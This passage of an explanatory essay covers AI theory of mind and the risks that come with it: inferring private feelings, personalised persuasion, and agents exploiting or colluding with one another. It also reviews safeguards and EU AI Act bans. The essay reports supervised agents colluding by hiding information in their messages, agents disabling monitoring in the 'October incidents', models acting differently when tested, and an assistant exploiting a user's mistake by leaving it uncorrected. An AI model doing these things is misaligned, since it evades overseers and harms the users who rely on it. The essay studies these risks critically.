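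On privacy, Nguyen cites research in which language models inferred people's age, education and other characteristics from their writing, even after anonymisation. Nguyen expected beliefs and preferences to become exposed in the same way. *Lie detection and language models* (Philosophy bear, 2026), which reports a blogger's own test, suggests that hidden feelings can already be exposed. The test uses a database of videos in which 80 people each described someone they liked and someone they disliked, once truthfully and once pretending the opposite. Observers who watched the videos could tell which statements were honest only 51.8% of the time, barely better than guessing.

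The blogger trained simple classifiers on the activations of Ministral-3-8B, a small model, as it processed written transcripts. The classifiers classified 74.8% of the statements correctly, and 87.4% of the time they correctly picked the false statement from two by the same person. With further labelled statements by that person, the figure rose to 94.3%, though the blogger considers this result provisional because information about the answers may have leaked into the training. The classifiers seemed to detect how the speaker really felt about the other person rather than lying itself.

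GPT-5.6 Sol, a far larger model, picked the false statement in only 69.2% of the pairs when asked directly. It may therefore be possible to extract more about someone's feelings from a text with a small model than a chatbot can report. But the statements were produced on request and all concerned one subject, which probably made them easier to judge than ordinary messages.

Nguyen also expects better theory of mind to help people run personalised misinformation campaigns. The evidence that personalising a message makes it more persuasive is mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews one experiment in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about the other person, and large studies in which tailoring added little to a strong generic prompt. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research in which tailoring political arguments to people's demographics or initial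 attitudes had a small effect compared with the size of the model, its later training, or instructions to use particular rhetorical strategies. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, language models outperformed people at writing donation appeals, but correctly personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of two studies.

Models may not need to understand a particular person to persuade them. In *Do large language models have a planning theory of mind?* (2025), people did 11% better than o1-preview, an early reasoning model, at a persuasion task that required finding out about the other person's mental states. The model did better than people when it was given the other person's preferences. A follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), used a task in which the persuader tries to get someone to choose one of three policy proposals. The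 best facts to reveal depend on what that person already knows and values. As the title indicates, models can persuade without planning around that person's knowledge and values.

This suggests that models persuade people more by producing good arguments than by tailoring them to individuals. But the studies of tailoring mostly used demographics, personality or stated attitudes, not a specific mistake noticed during a conversation. An assistant can exploit Ann's mistake about the guarantee without persuading her of anything, by not correcting it.

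People may also be poor judges of how a system affects them. In experiments reported in *Sensed but Not Told*, changing a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently change how much they donated. Asking users whether they trust an assistant therefore wouldn't show whether it had influenced their decisions.

*Tailored to you* describes a study in which personalisation made users more likely to see an AI as a friend rather than a tool, and to think that AI is conscious. Users can form these impressions even when the system misunderstands them. For example, a chatbot that remembers a person's name and favourite film may seem attentive but miss that the person is in trouble.

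Nguyen's three remaining risks are that AI agents exploit one another, escalate conflicts or secretly collude. The survey's evidence includes simulated war games in which models' decisions sometimes led to nuclear exchanges, and experiments in which agents under supervision colluded by hiding information in their messages. Zhou and colleagues later found that predicting a partner's mental state raised an agent's score more in competitive conversations than in cooperative ones, which fits the concern about exploitation. None of this evidence shows that theory of mind is the cause. A model might escalate a war game because it misreads its opponent, in which case a better theory of mind would help.

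### Safeguards and the evidence for them

A system that is unsure what someone wants can ask before acting. Suppose an assistant assigns a probability of 0.95 to Ann letting it delete some old files. Deleting them is worth 1 point to her if she agrees and −50 if she doesn't, and answering a question takes 0.2 points' worth of her time. Deleting without asking is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.55 points on average, and asking first is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.75. Deleting without asking would be better only if the probability were above 0.996.

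That calculation fails if the assistant's probabilities are wrong. A system that is confidently mistaken about Ann's wishes won't ask, so the rule should depend on the stakes as well as on the system's stated confidence. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) provides some evidence for this, though from agents that use software tools, not from inferences about people. Its method accepts a change to an agent's plan only if the change has a high predicted benefit and passes a separate check. The check rejected many harmful changes that had looked beneficial. In one case, the method deferred a high-risk change that the system was confident about.

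OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, advises human approval for consequential actions because monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity. Approval would have helped in the October incidents only if the agents had treated changes to monitoring as consequential. It is safer for ordinary software to require approval for such changes, however the agent interprets its instructions. OpenAI says it is working to make monitoring harder for models to disable.

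Deploying such reasoning safely requires limiting what a system infers or stores. A household robot needs to know for a few minutes where Ann thinks her mug is, but it doesn't need a permanent note that she seems to dislike Ben. Deleting such notes protects her if someone later gains access to the robot's memory. This matters particularly when the records are readable, because an employer or a thief could then easily read them too.

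It is harder to stop a system from inferring something in the first place. In the blogger's test, information about people's feelings could be read from a small model's activations, even though the model hadn't been told to look for it. A rule against storing feelings wouldn't remove the signs of them from the messages. The research on tailored arguments suggests that withholding personal data would do more to protect privacy than to make models less persuasive.

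Nguyen suggests removing or suppressing dangerous abilities inside the model through methods such as unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge or skills, and changes to its activations. But the assistant needs the same ability to notice Ann's mistake about the guarantee whether it then corrects the mistake or exploits it. In experiments on models' internal mechanisms, some of the components that track beliefs also tracked other things, such as outdated photographs or where things are in a text, so removing them could make the model worse at ordinary tasks.

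**Vetoes.** A system can simulate the consequences of an action and reject it if they look bad, as MENTIS does with unsafe or illegal options. *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* describes a system that also filters possible actions, but the paper states that these filters "are not safety mechanisms", because they act on predicted expected values. Such a filter may allow the system to mislead Ann if it predicts that she won't mind. The values also have to include her interests, so the paper calls for objectives that take account of the other person, along with consent and disclosure that an AI is taking part.

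**Formal rules for changing someone's state.** Brännström and Nieves propose a stricter kind of veto. In their language, C-MT, a designer describes an emotional state with several variables, including whether events fit the person's needs and goals, who is accountable for those events, and how much control is possible. The designer also specifies how each action changes these variables. A "forbids to cause" rule then excludes actions that have a particular effect. A solver program searches for sequences of actions that obey the rules at every step, so it can reject a plan that frightens someone halfway through, even if the person is calm again by the end.

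The result depends on which rules the designer chooses. Brännström and Nieves model two psychological principles. Hedonic emotion regulation aims to increase positive emotions and reduce negative ones, while utilitarian regulation is based on whether an emotion is useful. A strict hedonic rule might forbid an assistant from telling Ann that the kettle has no guarantee, because the news would disappoint her. A utilitarian rule could allow it, since her disappointment might stop her from making a bad purchase. Many manipulators try to keep people happy, so a designer would also need rules about false beliefs.

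A proof that a plan obeys such rules applies only to the system's model of a person. It can establish that no step in the plan makes the modelled Ann afraid, but whether the real Ann becomes afraid depends on how accurately the system has judged her present state and how well the psychological theory describes her reactions.

**Testing systems in interaction.** Most theory-of-mind tests ask about people in a story, which *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* calls "spectatorial". For every goal in their experiment, Slater and colleagues also wrote a story in which the goal comes true and asked the models about each character's beliefs. GPT-5 failed these questions for 102 of the 440 false-belief tasks, yet it produced the required beliefs in 74 of those 102. A safety evaluator who relied on the questions would have underestimated what GPT-5 could do.

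Experience with deployed systems also supports this kind of testing. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. Before restoring limited access, it also began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more visibility and control.

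Interactive tests also have weaknesses. Slater and colleagues' characters followed every instruction the model gave, and simulated partners may react differently from real people. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Researchers could test a model's inclinations by giving it a task where deceiving someone would help but isn't required, and counting how often it deceives. For a care or companion system, they would also need to ask real users, with their consent, whether its inferences about them were right, and have a person ready to step in.

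### What European law bans

The EU AI Act bans some of these uses. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies when the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also prohibits systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, where significant harm is likely.

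These conditions exclude much ordinary persuasion. An assistant that lets Ann buy a kettle under a false impression may break consumer law, but an unwanted kettle is unlikely to count as significant harm. An assistant that used the same technique to sell her a ruinous loan would come much closer to meeting the conditions for the ban.

Article 5 also prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit this ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing patterns. An employer may not use a camera to judge whether staff are bored, but the ban does not cover software that guesses this from the wording of their emails, or software that infers their beliefs or goals. The blogger's test used only transcripts, so a modern language model depends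 less on the type of evidence than this ban does.

The bans have applied since February 2025. In June 2026, the Council gave final approval to the Digital Omnibus, a package that changes other parts of the Act, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The package delays some compliance requirements, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains, and simplifies obligations for smaller organisations. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) describes the law's main provisions as unchanged.

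The package also added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to the bans on manipulation and on inferring emotions.

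Outside work and education, the Act doesn't ban a companion app from inferring that Ann is lonely. But data-protection law restricts what the app may do with that information, and the Act bans the app from using her loneliness to manipulate her in a way likely to cause significant harm.
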